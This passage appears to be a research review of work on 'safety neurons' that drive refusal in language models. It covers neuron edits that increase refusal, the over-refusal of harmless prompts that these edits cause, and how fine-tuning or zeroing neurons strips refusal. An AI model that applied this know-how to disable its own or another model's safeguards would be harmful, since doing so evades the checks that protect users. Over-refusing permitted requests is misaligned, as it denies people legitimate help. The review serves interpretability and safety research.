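For each edit, Eswar and colleagues tried up to 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows set to zero. They reported the combination that produced the most refusals while keeping perplexity below 100 and refusals of the matched harmless prompts at or below 10%. Picking the best of many settings somewhat inflates the results, though neighbouring settings usually came within 0.1 to 0.2 of the reported result.

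### Random rows in the same layers

On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared each LRP edit with three layer-matched random edits:

| Type of request | Share refused after the LRP edit | Share refused after zeroing random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly matters here, unlike in the general test. For hate, the LRP edit raised refusal by about 0.33 from the unedited model's 0.488. The gap between the LRP and random edits is larger, at 0.54, because the random edits lowered refusal.

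The penalty in the score steers the real edit away from rows that matter for ordinary text, but nothing does this for the random rows, so the two sets also differ in more than their link to refusal. The medical and legal edits zero 10% of all rows, and even with the penalty they reduce accuracy on mathematics problems to zero. Zeroing random rows at that rate may leave a model that can't write a coherent refusal. A stricter control would draw the random rows from those that rank equally low on ordinary text. Eswar and colleagues ran the layer-matched refusal test only for LRP and only on this model.

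Mean activation failed in the opposite direction. Zeroing the neurons it selected cut refusal of hate requests from 0.488 to 0.124, which made the model less safe, even though mean activation was the most repeatable of the rankings tested for refusal.

### Different rows, similar refusals

LRP and IG both raised refusal, but their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 for two random selections. This means that about 6% to 11% of the rows in each list also appear in the other, not 3% to 6% as Eswar and colleagues describe.

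The attribution method affected which rows were selected much more than the type of harm did. On Qwen3-8B, the index was 0.445 between LRP's top rows for hate and its top rows for crime, but only 0.049 between LRP's and IG's top rows for hate.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can increase it. This is the most likely explanation, but the overlap alone doesn't prove it. On Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the top 1% is about 1,500 rows, and these shared rows could account for much of the effect of both edits. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would settle this, as it did for the neurons linked to cultural knowledge. The overlap was also measured in the top 1% of rows by contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, while the edits for hate on this model zeroed 2% of rows for LRP and 0.5% for IG, after the penalty.

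*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion, finding that a cone of directions in activation space influences refusal, rather than a single direction. If several directions can each trigger a refusal, it is more plausible that different sets of rows could too.

The better method also depended on the model. On the two smaller Llama models, IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons. The largest gap was 0.806 to 0.414, for adult requests on the 1B model. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each method did better in about half the categories. Eswar and colleagues suggest that each method does well where its scores concentrate in the layers that compute refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 44% of LRP's top rows for hate are in the last third of the network, while 40% of IG's are in the first third. They proposed this explanation after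 seeing the results, so it still needs testing on a new model.

### The cost of the edits

The edited models rarely refused the matched harmless prompts, but on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, the share refused rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which started at 0.51, by 0.22 to 0.34. The table compares these edits with edits to random rows on Llama 3.1 8B. SorryBench is a separate set of harmful requests covering 45 categories.

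| Edit | Harmful test requests refused | SorryBench requests refused | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, hate | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| IG, hate | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| Random, hate | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −0.43 |
| LRP, crime | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.32 |
| IG, crime | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Random, crime | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.50 |

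After the LRP edit for crime, the model refused 91% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones that looked harmful. It may have become more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, rather than better at recognising danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off when steering models along refusal directions. The directions for 11 kinds of refusal differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

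The classifier that judged the answers is another weakness. It responds to the wording of refusals, and the edit targets the tokens that open a refusal, so a model that had only learned to begin with "Unfortunately" could score well. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it is unlikely given the strong results on SorryBench. However, edits to random rows scored 0.78 and 0.84 on that benchmark, so it barely separates the selected rows from random ones. Better evidence would come from human ratings or a judge that checks whether the answer contains harmful help.

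### Refusing and sounding like a refusal

Wording and behaviour can come apart, as Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, showed for Qwen3-4B. They scrambled letters in the harmful keywords of a prompt and recorded how each MLP neuron's activation changed. Multiplying this change by the neuron's direct effect on a refusal margin gave its score. They then ran three tests on the top 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons:

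- Zeroing the 50 neurons lowered the refusal margin by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.
- Pasting their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones reproduced 89.5% of the difference in the margin and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts they tried.
- Restoring their original activations on scrambled prompts brought back 107.7% of the lost margin.

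The 50 neurons control how the model refuses more than whether it does, although by these measures they look like a nearly complete mechanism for refusal. Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the answer changed in 80% of cases, but only three answers complied, all with disclaimers. In most cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical.

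Even this result depends on how the researchers classify answers. In another experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues zeroed 50 top neurons and judged from the first 60 tokens of each answer that 12 of 14 refusals had turned into compliance. An answer that warns of harm without giving the requested help could count as compliance in one analysis and not in the other.

The selected neurons also depended on the choice of target. Using a different refusal token to define the margin gave a list that overlapped with the original by only 30%, although lists from two random halves of the prompts shared 47 of 50 neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons in Gemma 2 9B had no effect on the margin, so the result didn't hold for every model.

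### Five claims and the uses that need them

A claim like "these neurons control refusal" can mean at least five things, and each use of safety neurons depends on a different meaning.

| Claim | Meaning | Use that needs it | Evidence for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | changing these neurons is enough to change the behaviour | editing a model | strong for hate and crime, with high costs |
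| Specific | changing comparable random neurons doesn't have the same effect | editing guided by a ranking | good for LRP on one Llama model and for 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B |
| Necessary | the behaviour fails without these neurons | monitoring that must not miss a case | not tested in the audit; mixed elsewhere |
| Unique | no other set of neurons would do | protecting neurons during fine-tuning | against |
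| Complete | the list includes every neuron that contributes | arguing that a behaviour is absent | none |

Eswar and colleagues claim only sufficiency and specificity, and say they do not test necessity or uniqueness. Anyone who wants to edit a model can accept that limit, because they need only one set of rows that works, but they still have to accept the edit's drawbacks.

How much refusal depends on these neurons varies widely between models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* identified 48 to 130 safety neurons in each of ten vision-language models and replaced their activations with averages from safe prompts. Refusal of directly harmful requests fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. In some of the models, such as Qwen3-4B, the change was mostly a loss of stock refusal phrases.

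Necessity matters for monitoring only if developers want assurance that a harmful answer can't occur without a change in the monitored neurons. A monitor also has to track refusal itself. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples until they stopped refusing, and a linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts using the models' activations. Such a classifier would show that the model represented a prompt as harmful, but not that it would refuse.

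*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also tested protection during fine-tuning by freezing every layer up to the depth where refusal appeared to form. With few harmful examples, freezing helped in four of six models. With 100 examples, refusal fell to nearly zero in all six, and the evidence suggested that changes above the frozen layers were responsible. An earlier study by Wei and colleagues, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), found that freezing worked only with 10 training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen. If fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen neurons, as that study suggests, then freezing them wouldn't be enough to protect refusal, even if they were the only set linked to refusal in the original model.

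When a model has no unique set of safety neurons, its safety mechanism is harder to describe, but this redundancy can help developers who want safety to be hard to remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to rely less on any one feature for safe behaviour, and their refusals survived the removal of safety neurons much better than those of the original models. Removing those neurons also harmed ordinary abilities more, so an attacker would have to give up more of the model's usefulness.

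The problem of uniqueness also arises for behaviours other than refusal and in small models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies this kind of exhaustive check to pretrained language models by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. This is possible only for small groups, because even 20 neurons have more than a million subsets.

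Completeness is the hardest claim to support, because inactive backup neurons may have no measurable effect until other neurons are disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) proposed completeness as a separate test for circuits after finding that new attention heads took over when the main ones were disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually restore only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study, so a main component typically still looks important and is harder to miss than its backups.

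*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looked for backup neurons by disabling the safety neurons it had found and repeating the search. The first of three searches found only 38% to 78% of the combined total. The third still added 3 to 30 neurons per model, so the final lists may be incomplete.

The same study shows why failing to find neurons for a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. It also searched for neurons that make models refuse because of a harmful image, pairing every image with a neutral question. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the time in this test, but the search found no such neurons in it.
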